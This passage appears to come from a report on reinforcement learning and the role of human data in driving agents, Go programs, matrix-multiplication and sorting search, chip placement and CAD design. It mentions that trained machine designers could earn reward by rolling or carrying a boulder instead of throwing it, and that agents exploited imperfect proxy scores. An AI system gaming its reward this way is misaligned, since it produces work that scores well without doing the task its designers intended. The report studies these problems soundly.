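| Self-play with human anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds compared with plain self-play. The at-fault collision rate was 1.4% with ten minutes of data, 0.6% with three hours and 0.8% with 30 hours, so data beyond the first half hour added little safety. The agent also didn't need a good driver to imitate. On its own, the 30-minute imitator reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, while the agent tied to it did so in 97%.

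However, plain self-play also succeeded in 97% of scenes. The human anchor reduced collisions but made the agent leave the road more often, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. There is still a good case for preferring the anchored agent, because its collisions were milder. The impact changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour in only 2% of its at-fault collisions, compared with 23% for plain self-play.

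Some of the benefit may have come from slower driving, which is only partly a matter of convention. Anchored agents took 64 steps on average to finish a scene, while agents trained by plain self-play took 38. Training used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so arriving 26 steps later reduced the value of the reward by about 23%, which encouraged plain self-play agents to drive faster. A better reward might have fixed that without human examples, but designing one takes work. Cornelisse and colleagues mention that GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play driving system, needed nine hand-tuned reward terms.

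The plain self-play agent also relied on human input, since both agents trained on roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. When trained on only ten scenes, even the anchored agent caused a collision in 14% of tests. Its 30 minutes of demonstrations were enough only when it also had a wide range of realistic situations to practise in.

In the 200 test scenes with the most crossing paths, where coordination mattered most, at-fault collisions rose to 2.6% for the agent with 30 minutes of data and 4.9% for plain self-play. SMART, an imitation model with 52 days of data, had 2.7%, so the first agent's lead over imitation nearly disappeared. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the agent, which made some collisions nearly unavoidable. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested against simple simulated drivers that do react, but not against live people or on real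 roads.

### How can an amateur's trick beat a Go champion?

A perfect Go strategy would be safe against any opponent, so convention can't explain a failure in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games, even though human amateurs could beat that program.

The *adversary* program started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. Its tree search worked like AlphaZero's, except that it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

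The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The trick worked only when KataGo used little or no search. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a rule restricting when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

A new adversary trained against the protected version of KataGo found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

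Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records. Without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

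The zero-sum guarantee applies to an exact equilibrium strategy, but KataGo's network only approximates one, and it learns from positions in games against itself. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, it has no reason to keep attacking the ring when playing one side or to defend it when playing the other. The mistake then goes unpunished, and training has little chance to correct it.

DORA beats top human players at two-player Diplomacy but has a similar weakness. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent specifically to exploit it, and that agent won 90.5% of its games against DORA. Part of the reason is that Diplomacy players move simultaneously, which makes a fixed opponent with predictable habits easier to exploit than in Go.

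### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings of stones. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new network that ran just 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games even when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence:

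- Practice on chosen positions. They continued to attack KataGo's official networks as its developers added more ring positions. A new adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 simulations per move. The developers then added positions from that attack too, but yet another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, which ran 65,536 simulations per move.
- Repeated attack and defence. Over nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for this KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move.
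- A different network. They trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, and it fell for ring attacks as well.

KataGo could learn to resist any particular attack fairly easily, and *Adversarial policies in Go* describes defending against fixed attacks in general as quick and easy. But KataGo didn't apply what it had learned to slightly different rings of stones. People find these differences unimportant and can handle all the variants equally well. One adversary also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. That adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move, but did less well against deeper search.

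KataGo's training has continued since May 2024, so these results don't show how vulnerable its current networks are.

### Would human games have helped?

Neither team compared two Go programs that differed only in whether they used human games, so neither directly tested whether those games help. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, since their experiment with a transformer ruled out the convolutional network as the cause. A program that trains only against itself may see too little variety. People could supply some, and amateurs can easily learn to defend against the ring attack.

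But human game records would probably have done little to fix this weakness. Thousands of people could study KataGo after its release in 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the attack before them. Ordinary games between strong players are unlikely to contain many examples, because a strong player would see the capture coming. A penalty for departing from human moves might not help much either, since KataGo's error is in judging who is winning. The hand-picked ring positions were much more targeted human help, and even they protected KataGo mainly against variants it had trained on.

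Wang and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, such as AlphaStar's league. Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence, with one attacker at a time, resembled a small version of this but weren't enough. A broader league might do better, but it would need much more computing power.

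## Can algorithms and logic circuits be found by trial and error alone?

Many design tasks have no other player, so conventions and hostile opponents don't matter. A program either sorts its input correctly or doesn't, and an engineer can measure a circuit's area. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to find matrix algorithms, sorting programs and adder circuits without human examples, and some of the results beat the best designs known at the time. But simpler search methods that involve no learning soon matched or beat several of these results.

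### Design as a game for one player

To turn a design task into a game, someone has to define the state, the possible actions, when the game ends and how it is scored. For a program that sorts three numbers, the state could be the instructions written so far, and each action could add one more instruction. The game ends after a limited number of steps, and the score rewards correct output and a short program.

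The table shows these choices for three systems. DeepMind's AlphaTensor searches for ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, and its AlphaDev searches for sorting programs. NVIDIA's PrefixRL designs circuits that add binary numbers.

| | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev | PrefixRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The part of the calculation still missing | The program so far and its effect on test inputs | The layout of a working adder |
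| Action | Add one multiplication | Add one instruction | Add or remove one node |
| Starting point | No multiplications | An empty program | One of two standard adders |
| Score | Number of multiplications | Correct outputs, and length or running time | Reduction in area and delay |
| Limits set by people | Allowed coefficients | Allowed instructions and rules for using them | Rules for a valid adder; weights for area and delay |

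### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The schoolbook way to multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B computes each of the four entries of the result C from two products. For example, c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁. That makes eight multiplications in all. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, which Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, write out as follows:

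- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The entries of C are then c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ and c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. In c₂₁, for instance, the two a₂₂b₁₁ terms cancel, leaving the correct value, a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁.

Strassen's method needs more additions, but it is faster for large matrices because the entries can themselves be blocks of numbers, and multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them. Applied twice, the method multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Applied repeatedly to N×N matrices, it makes the work grow as N^2.81 instead of N³.

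### How does AlphaTensor play?

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for these algorithms into a game. The game's state is a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional grid with one cell for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of their product C. A cell starts at 1 if the product of those entries of A and B is one of the terms added to get that entry of C, and at 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices, eight of the 64 cells start at 1.

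Each move is one multiplication. The player chooses three lists of coefficients, u, v and w. The list u selects which entries of A to add up, v does the same for B, and w selects which entries of C receive the product. The game then subtracts uᵢvⱼwₖ from each cell (i, j, k). When every cell is zero, the moves together form a correct algorithm, so it doesn't need to be tested.

Strassen's algorithm is a seven-move game. Its first product, m₁, has u = v = w = (1, 0, 0, 1). Subtracting it clears two of the eight 1s but puts −1 in six cells that were empty, so 12 cells are now nonzero. The number of nonzero cells rises whichever of Strassen's products comes first. A player who always tried to clear the most cells would never start this way, so some lookahead or a good value function is needed to find the algorithm.

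The player loses one point per move, so Strassen's algorithm scores −7 and the schoolbook method −8. A player that runs out of moves loses further points, based on an upper bound on the number of moves still needed, so even a failed game gives some information about how close it came.

AlphaTensor learns with a modified version of AlphaZero's loop of search and training. Most matrix sizes of interest allow more than 10¹² moves, so the search considers only a sample that the network proposes. The search also uses an optimistic estimate of the score instead of the average, because a designer only needs to find a good algorithm once.

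### Examples without a human author

Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easier than starting from 8,633 and finding the factors. Similarly, building a tensor from a list of moves takes only arithmetic, but breaking one into a short list of moves is very hard. Fawzi and colleagues therefore generated 5 million training examples by choosing random moves and adding up the results. Each example paired a tensor with a list of moves that solved it, though not necessarily the shortest list.

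AlphaTensor learned to imitate these synthetic demonstrations while also practising on the real matrix problems. Combining the two worked substantially better than either alone, even though random tensors have different properties from the real ones. Fawzi and colleagues also added AlphaTensor's own best games to the examples. AlphaTensor therefore relied on a good deal of supervised learning, though none of it used human demonstrations.

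AlphaTensor also had no opponent to keep the difficulty matched to its skill, as self-play does, so Fawzi and colleagues varied the problems instead. Each game began with a random matrix size up to 5×5, and learning on some sizes helped with others. They also rewrote each problem in about 100,000 random coordinate systems, since a solution in any of them converts back to an ordinary algorithm. But all the sizes came up equally often throughout training, so the problems didn't become harder as AlphaTensor improved.

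### Random walks catch up

AlphaTensor trained for a week, with 64 TPU cores updating the network and 1,600 processes playing games. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. The method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0.

Kauers and Moosbauer soon improved on some of AlphaTensor's results without any learning. They started from a correct algorithm and changed it at random in ways that kept it correct. One such change, a *flip*, applies to any two products that share a factor:

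A⊗B⊗C + A⊗B′⊗C′ = A⊗(B + B′)⊗C + A⊗B′⊗(C′ − C)

Here A⊗B⊗C means "multiply A by B and add the product to the results listed in C". The flip adds something to one product and subtracts it through the other. Occasionally, a series of flips produces products that can be merged, much as xy + xz becomes x(y + z). The merge removes one multiplication from the algorithm.

The table compares the numbers of multiplications:

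| Matrices | Arithmetic | Best before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Kauers and Moosbauer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | Modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Ordinary | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | Ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |

Nearly all of the flip-graph searches started from the schoolbook method. The exception was 5×5 matrices modulo 2, where walks from the schoolbook method got stuck at 97 multiplications. Kauers and Moosbauer instead started from a 96-multiplication algorithm found by AlphaTensor, a machine-learning system, and reached 95 within seconds.

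Flip-graph search has since become much faster. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that got from the schoolbook method to 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices in about 40 seconds on average, using one GPU. This speed can't be compared fairly with AlphaTensor's, because AlphaTensor learned many sizes at once and its developers didn't know that 47 was possible, while Medley and colleagues tuned their search for each size. For 5×5 matrices, their five-minute runs ended at about 108 multiplications on average, far above the current modulo-2 record of 93. Still, flip-graph searches hold the modulo-2 records for 5×5, 6×6 and 7×7 matrices. Medley and colleagues lowered the 7×7 record from 248 to 245.

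### Sorting programs from an empty page

A sorting routine in a software library splits a long list into short pieces, so it repeatedly calls small programs that sort three, four or five numbers. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) looked for better versions of these programs with AlphaDev, another descendant of AlphaZero. AlphaDev builds a program from processor instructions, such as "copy this value" or "compare these two". After each instruction, an evaluator runs the program on test inputs and counts the correct outputs.

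AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the human benchmark. For five numbers it had 42 instead of 46, and for four it tied at 28. One saving came from computing the minimum of A and B instead of A, B and C, which works because an earlier step already guarantees B ≤ C. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted the new routines, which sped up sorting by as much as 70% for five numbers but only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000.

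Mankowitz and colleagues also compared AlphaDev with a random search that edits programs without learning. They ran the search both from an empty program and from a near-optimal one:

- From an empty program, it didn't find the best programs for lists of fixed length, and for lists of varying length it found no working program at all.
- From a near-optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on fixed lengths with less computation. For varying lengths, its programs were slower than AlphaDev's.

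So an existing solution can replace a lot of learning, but it can also keep the search close to that solution. The programs may also have been slower because the search minimised the number of instructions, which is a poor guide to speed when a program has branches. Measuring the running time after every edit would have taken too long. AlphaDev's network learned to predict running time, so AlphaDev had to measure fewer than 0.002% of its programs.

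Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed to have proved, by checking about 10³² possibilities, that no program for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, wrote a 14-instruction program that uses a loop and a 15-instruction program with no branches. The proof presumably covered only the kinds of program AlphaDev could build. The 15-instruction program looks up where each number belongs in a small table, which was probably impossible within AlphaDev's rules. A restriction that makes the search manageable can therefore rule out the best answer. In Neri's tests, AlphaDev's version took 6% to 29% longer than a plain C++ version he wrote, which compiles to 18 instructions.

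Unlike reinforcement learning, exhaustive search can prove that nothing better exists within its rules. Sorting networks are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two values and swap them if they are out of order. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) proves that a network for 11 numbers needs at least 35 such steps and one for 12 needs at least 39. The main search for 11 numbers took less than five hours on one 24-core processor.

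### Adders with a chip design tool in the loop

People add numbers by hand from right to left, carrying digits as they go. The simplest adder circuit does the same, so the leftmost digit may not be final until a carry has passed through every other position. Faster adders work out the carries for several groups of positions in parallel and then combine them, but this takes more circuitry. Engineers have proposed many compromises between *delay* (the time a circuit needs) and area (the chip space it takes up).

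*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) trained agents to find better adder circuits. It represents an adder as a grid, where each node combines the carries of two neighbouring groups of bits. A 64-bit adder has 1,953 positions where the agent can add or remove a node. A repair program then adds any missing parts, so the result is always a working adder. Each episode starts from either the simplest adder or a fast design from 1960. Both are human designs, but the agent doesn't learn to imitate them.

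The reward is the reduction in area and delay from one circuit to the next, so the agent always has to improve on its latest design. A synthesis tool measures both by converting the grid into logic gates and optimising them, which takes about 36 seconds for a 64-bit adder. Even with 192 processes running the tool in parallel, training for 500,000 steps took about five days. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero ran more than a trillion simulations in three days.

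PrefixRL's 64-bit adders were up to 30.2% smaller than earlier designs with the same delay, and its 32-bit adders were up to 16.0% smaller. When Roy and colleagues tried some of these adders with a commercial tool and a newer chip technology, the adders beat the tool's own at all but the shortest delay.

In another experiment, agents trained with a simple formula for area and delay instead of the slow tool. By that formula, their 32-bit adders beat all the earlier designs, including those from simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes without learning. After synthesis, though, the 1960 design could be both smaller and faster than these adders, because the formula did not quite match the area and delay of the synthesised circuits.

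### Language models that propose programs

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, brings human examples back in through a language model. The approach resembles that of FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system for mathematical problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a loop:

1. A user provides a first program, usually a simple one, and an evaluator that scores programs.
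2. A language model reads some of the better programs so far and writes modified versions.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best ones join the collection, and the loop repeats.

The collection partly serves as a self-play opponent, since each new program has to compete with increasingly good ones. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve also tries to keep different kinds of programs in the collection so that one early success doesn't dominate it.

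AlphaEvolve's language model learned from human text and code during pre-training, so it starts out knowing standard programming techniques. Users also contribute a lot by refining the problems they give it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months doing this, because they often discovered missing constraints only when they saw the results.

The same approach works with open models, which anyone can download and run. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. It also outperformed two other open-source systems on six of nine problems with the same budget. But all these systems use pre-trained models, so these comparisons test ways of organising the search, not the value of human text.

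### What do the matrix results say about human knowledge?

For 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, neither AlphaTensor nor the 2022 flip-graph search improved on Strassen's 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found an algorithm with 48, but it used complex numbers. Mathematicians then found a version without complex numbers, described in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). They also converted AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication algorithm for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix, replacing its complex numbers with rational numbers.

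AlphaEvolve may have succeeded where AlphaTensor failed because AlphaTensor could only use coefficients from a small set, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, and so could not have found an algorithm that needs complex numbers. This explanation is simpler than crediting human text. The systems also differed in computing power and in how they searched. To measure what human text contributes, someone would have to run the same search twice, with language models that differ only in whether their training data covered the subject.

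For 4×4 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor and flip-graph search both reduced the number of multiplications from 49 to 47 without using Strassen's algorithm or any other clever human solution. Flip-graph search started from the schoolbook method, which is little more than the definition of matrix multiplication. But people invented the flip, so the search had mathematical insight built into its possible moves. In this case, knowing how to change a solution was more useful than having a collection of good ones.

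### Why do these problems suit trial and error?

All of these systems have an evaluator that is hard to exploit. Simple algebra proves that a matrix algorithm is correct, and testing every possible ordering proves that a short sorting program is correct. PrefixRL's rules guarantee that each adder works, so the evaluator only has to measure its area and delay.

Most of the evaluators are also fast. The search by Medley and colleagues makes more than a billion moves per second, partly because the moves are compact. In arithmetic modulo 2, each factor for matrices up to 8×8 fits in one 64-bit number, so a GPU can find matching factors with a single built-in instruction.

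Finding a first success is also less of a problem here than in StarCraft or Minecraft. Flip-graph search and PrefixRL start with a correct solution and move only to other correct solutions. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev don't start with a correct solution, but both get partial credit for one that is nearly right.

These advantages shrink as the design grows. Three numbers can come in six orders and five numbers in 120, so an evaluator can check them all almost instantly. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 77 years.

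## Why do engineering design systems still start from examples?

The sorting programs and adders in the last section were small, and their evaluators were hard to exploit. Larger engineering designs are harder to learn by trial and error. A full evaluation of a chip layout takes many hours, and a random list of drawing commands rarely produces a solid object. Developers use examples to address both problems. For chips, examples help to predict or define a good layout. For mechanical parts and circuits, they help a system succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

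### Placing a chip's blocks one at a time

A modern chip contains large ready-made blocks called *macros*, many of them memory, and millions of tiny logic gates called *standard cells*. The positions of the macros strongly affect how long the wires are and how fast the chip can run. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), a team at Google, turned macro placement into a game for one player in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. Google later named the system AlphaChip. It works as follows:

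1. Divide the chip's surface into a grid.
2. A neural network reads the components and their connections, then picks a free grid cell for the first macro.
3. The network places the remaining macros in the same way, one per move.
4. A conventional program positions the standard cells around them.
5. A formula scores the layout, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring placements more likely.

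There are 1,000! ways to put 1,000 components into 1,000 cells, which is more than 10^2,500. The network gets no reward until it places the last macro, but every complete layout gets a score, so even random placements give it a score to learn from.

The score is a *proxy*, a quick substitute for the measurements engineers care about:

reward = −(wirelength + λ · congestion + γ · density)

For each set of connected points, the wirelength is estimated as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains them. If the points are at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8. Congestion measures how far the wires would exceed the space available for them, and density measures how crowded the components are. λ and γ set the weight of each term.

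AlphaChip had a supervised training stage but used no human demonstrations. The team first trained the part of the network that reads a circuit to predict the score of a finished layout. They used 10,000 layouts of five circuit blocks, all produced by earlier reinforcement learning runs and scored with the formula. The layouts ranged from poor ones, made by barely trained networks, to good ones.

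The team then used reinforcement learning to pre-train the whole network on older circuits, using up to 20 blocks from Google's TPU chips. The pre-trained network reached good placements sooner than one that started from random weights. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that in under six hours their method produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers.

### Did AlphaChip beat simpler methods?

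Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) questioned that result in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They tested Google's open-source version on public designs, after rebuilding some parts that Google had not released. Simulated annealing, which involves no learning, usually reached better proxy scores than Google's method, and a commercial tool generally produced better finished layouts. They also found that the proxy score was a weak guide to the final measurements, the same problem PrefixRL had with its simple formula for adders. They reported that Google's code used starting positions from a commercial tool and did worse without them.

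Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected mainly that the critics had skipped pre-training, so the method had no earlier experience to learn from. They added that the critics had used about a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, had stopped training too early, and had tested the method on designs for outdated manufacturing technology.

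In 2023, *Nature* added a note to the 2021 paper to tell readers that its claims were in question. In 2024 it published an addendum from the Google team, who also released a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Google says it has used AlphaChip on several later generations of TPU. This suggests that its engineers find the method useful, but doesn't show that it beats well-tuned annealing. Outsiders can't repeat Google's strongest comparisons because the circuits are confidential, and no published test has settled the question.

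Each side in the dispute called the other's comparison unfair because of what the program had received in advance, either starting positions or practice on earlier chips. Neither side tested human demonstrations, but the dispute shows how much can depend on less visible kinds of help.

### Learning the objective from expert layouts

Better search won't fix a proxy that is a poor guide to design quality. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) blame reward design for most of the gap between placement agents and human experts. Experts consider things that are hard to put into a formula, such as awkward notches and wasted space between macros. Finished expert layouts are easier to obtain than such a formula, so the team learned a reward from them.

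They collected 50 layouts, made with an expert's help, of a single chip design in each of two benchmark sets. A finished layout doesn't record the order in which anyone placed the macros. Chen and colleagues assumed an order and replayed the layout one macro at a time, which turned it into a demonstration with a state and an action at each step. They then tried two ways of learning a reward:

- *EIM-P* learns from comparisons. At each step, it treats the expert's position as better than a random legal one, and it fits a reward model to these pairs in the same way as for human preferences between a language model's responses.
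- *EIM-D* fits a function Q(s, a) that makes the expert's choices likely when the probability of an action is proportional to exp Q(s, a). It then works backwards to a reward, r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where s′ is the next state and V is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q over all actions there.

A placement network then learned by reinforcement learning from one of these rewards. It had the same architecture and training method as MaskPlace, an earlier agent rewarded for short wires between macros, so the comparison isolates the reward fairly well. On the two designs that supplied the expert layouts, the results were:

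| Design and measure (lower is better) | MaskPlace | EIM-D | EIM-P | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133, total wire (m) | 7.21 | 8.91 | 9.16 | 7.71 |
| ariane133, total signal delay beyond the limit (ns) | 3,760 | 3,067 | 3,147 | 2,767 |
| superblue1, total wire (m) | 139.4 | 121.5 | 132.8 | 108.5 |
| superblue1, total signal delay beyond the limit (100,000 ns) | 3.15 | 1.72 | 1.53 | 1.29 |

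On the first design, MaskPlace used less wire than the expert, but its signals arrived the latest of the four, which supports the argument about rewards. On the second, it shortened the wires between macros but ended up with the most wire overall, which shows another weakness of its objective. Chen and colleagues call their results comparable to the expert's, but the expert still did better on most measures, even on the designs the rewards came from.

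How well the rewards carried over to new designs depended on the method. The team measured a reward model's accuracy by how often it ranked the expert's position above a set of random ones. EIM-P was at least 99% accurate on both training designs and on a close relative of one of them. On superblue18, a very different chip, its accuracy was 9%, no better than an untrained model. Learning to tell an expert's choice from a random one is probably too easy a task, since a model can succeed by memorising where the macros went. EIM-D was less accurate on the training designs, at 77% and 78%, but reached 38% on superblue18.

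On seven new designs from the same benchmark set as superblue1, EIM-D used 9% less wire than MaskPlace on average. It also had the best average rank on five of six measures when compared with two other placement agents, a conventional optimiser and EIM-P. Chen and colleagues didn't compare these seven layouts with expert ones, so the results don't show whether EIM-D reaches expert level on a new chip.

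This system learns its reward from expert examples. The placement network is never trained to copy the experts' moves, and it can choose others if the reward scores them highly. But if all the experts make the same mistake, the system will learn it as part of the goal.

### Imitate until it builds, then practise

Legal moves are easy to guarantee in placement, because the program can offer the network only free grid cells. Valid designs are harder to guarantee in most design languages. A computer-aided design (CAD) model is often a short program that draws a closed outline, *extrudes* it into a solid, cuts a hole, and so on. If one line of the outline doesn't meet the next, there is no closed shape to extrude and the program may produce nothing. Similarly, one misplaced connection can stop a circuit from working in simulation.

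Several projects from 2025 and 2026 deal with this by starting with a language model pretrained on text and code, fine-tuning it on examples until enough of its designs are valid, and then applying reinforcement learning with a score from a simulator or from a comparison with a target shape.

Yan, He and colleagues (2026), in *RA-CAD*, taught a language model to turn written descriptions into CAD programs. Their examples came from two existing collections, with about 20,000 and 60,000 pairs of descriptions and programs. After the supervised stage, the model works in a loop. It writes a program, runs it, criticises the result and rewrites the program, for up to five rounds. Reinforcement learning rewards the whole sequence according to the final design:

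reward = 0.1 · F1 + 0.9 · e^(−CD)

F1 measures how well the lines, arcs and circles in the program match those in a reference program. CD, the *Chamfer distance*, measures the gap between points on the generated shape and points on the reference shape. The second term is zero if the program doesn't run. At a distance of 0.29, the finished system's average on one collection, e^(−CD) is about 0.75.

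*ReCAD* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started with about 90,000 models from DeepCAD, a collection of parts that people had designed. GPT-4o rewrote the models as Python programs with named dimensions and wrote descriptions of them. The team kept a program only if a picture of its output closely matched the original. The reward uses the lower of two scores, one for how much volume the generated shape shares with the reference and one for how similar their pictures are. A separate term rewards answers that follow the required format.

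*SAFTAC* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used three supervised stages to train a model to design analogue circuits, such as amplifiers. The model learned first to describe existing circuits, then to fill in a missing component, and finally to repair its own failed designs, using 921 corrections written by GPT-5.4, a stronger model. For reinforcement learning, the team built 8,626 design tasks from 114 circuits, with experts checking the data, and trained the model on a selection of them. The model chooses only the components and connections. A separate optimiser sets the component sizes, and a circuit simulator measures the result. A design earns −1 if its connections fail a basic check, +1 if it meets every specification, and 0 otherwise.

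As an alternative, Huang and colleagues gave partial credit for each specification met, and the success rate fell from 71.4% to 61.8%. Partial credit gives the same reward to two circuits that each meet three specifications out of four, even if one is a small change away from a solution and the other has a structure that can never meet the fourth.

The last example comes from Besiege, a game in which players build machines such as catapults out of blocks. For *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected descriptions of machines from the game's players and wrote some more. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro design a machine for each description and give its reasoning. Discarding designs that were invalid or didn't work left 9,982 examples. An invalid machine gets zero reward. A valid vehicle is rewarded for the distance it travels,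 and a valid thrower for how far and how high it throws a boulder. The team had to add rules against rolling or carrying the boulder, since either would earn distance without throwing.

### What can a group of failures teach?

All of these projects use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or a close variant. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

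advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Unlike AlphaGo's later training, this needs no value network to say what reward to expect, because the group's average does that job. But the method learns only from differences within the group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a part, and an invalid program scores zero:

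| Rewards of the eight attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 0 | 0 | 0 | All zero |
| One at 0.6, seven at 0 | 0.075 | 0.198 | +2.65 for the success, −0.38 for the others |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and four at 0 | 0.25 | 0.296 | +1.86, +1.18, +0.51, −0.17, and −0.85 for the failures |

In the first row, the formula gives 0/0. Software usually adds a tiny number to the denominator, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the weights, even if one program was a single character away from working.

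In the second row, one valid attempt is enough for the model to learn from. Its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, whether it scored 0.6 or 0.06, so at this stage training mostly teaches the model to produce something that builds. By the third row, half the attempts are valid, and the one that scored 0.2 now has a negative advantage, so the same formula now trains the model for quality instead of validity. If all eight attempts had perfect scores, the model would again learn nothing from them.

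If each attempt is valid with probability p, a group of eight contains at least one valid design with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That is 0.8% for p = 0.001, 8% for p = 0.01 and 57% for p = 0.1. A supervised stage that raises validity from one attempt in a thousand to one in ten therefore makes groups with at least one valid design about 70 times as common, even though 90% of the designs still fail. Human replays helped AlphaStar avoid the same exploration problem.

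Developers can also save computation by skipping updates on uninformative groups of attempts. In *CADENA*, Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rebuild a given 3D shape as a CAD program, one operation at a time. At each step, the model tries 32 possible next operations. The team discards the whole group if the rewards are practically equal or if no operation brings the design closer to the target. This filtering can't supply a successful attempt when the model hasn't produced one.

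When the model's best attempt at a problem scores below 0.8, ReCAD shows it a correct program for some of its attempts in the next group. Those attempts tend to score well, which creates the differences in score that GRPO needs, and training then makes the model more likely to produce those answers without seeing the correct program. Removing these hints raised the median shape error, measured as Chamfer distance times 1,000, from 34 to 43.

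### What happened without the supervised stage?

Three of the five studies tried reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning on examples:

| Study | Source of examples | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
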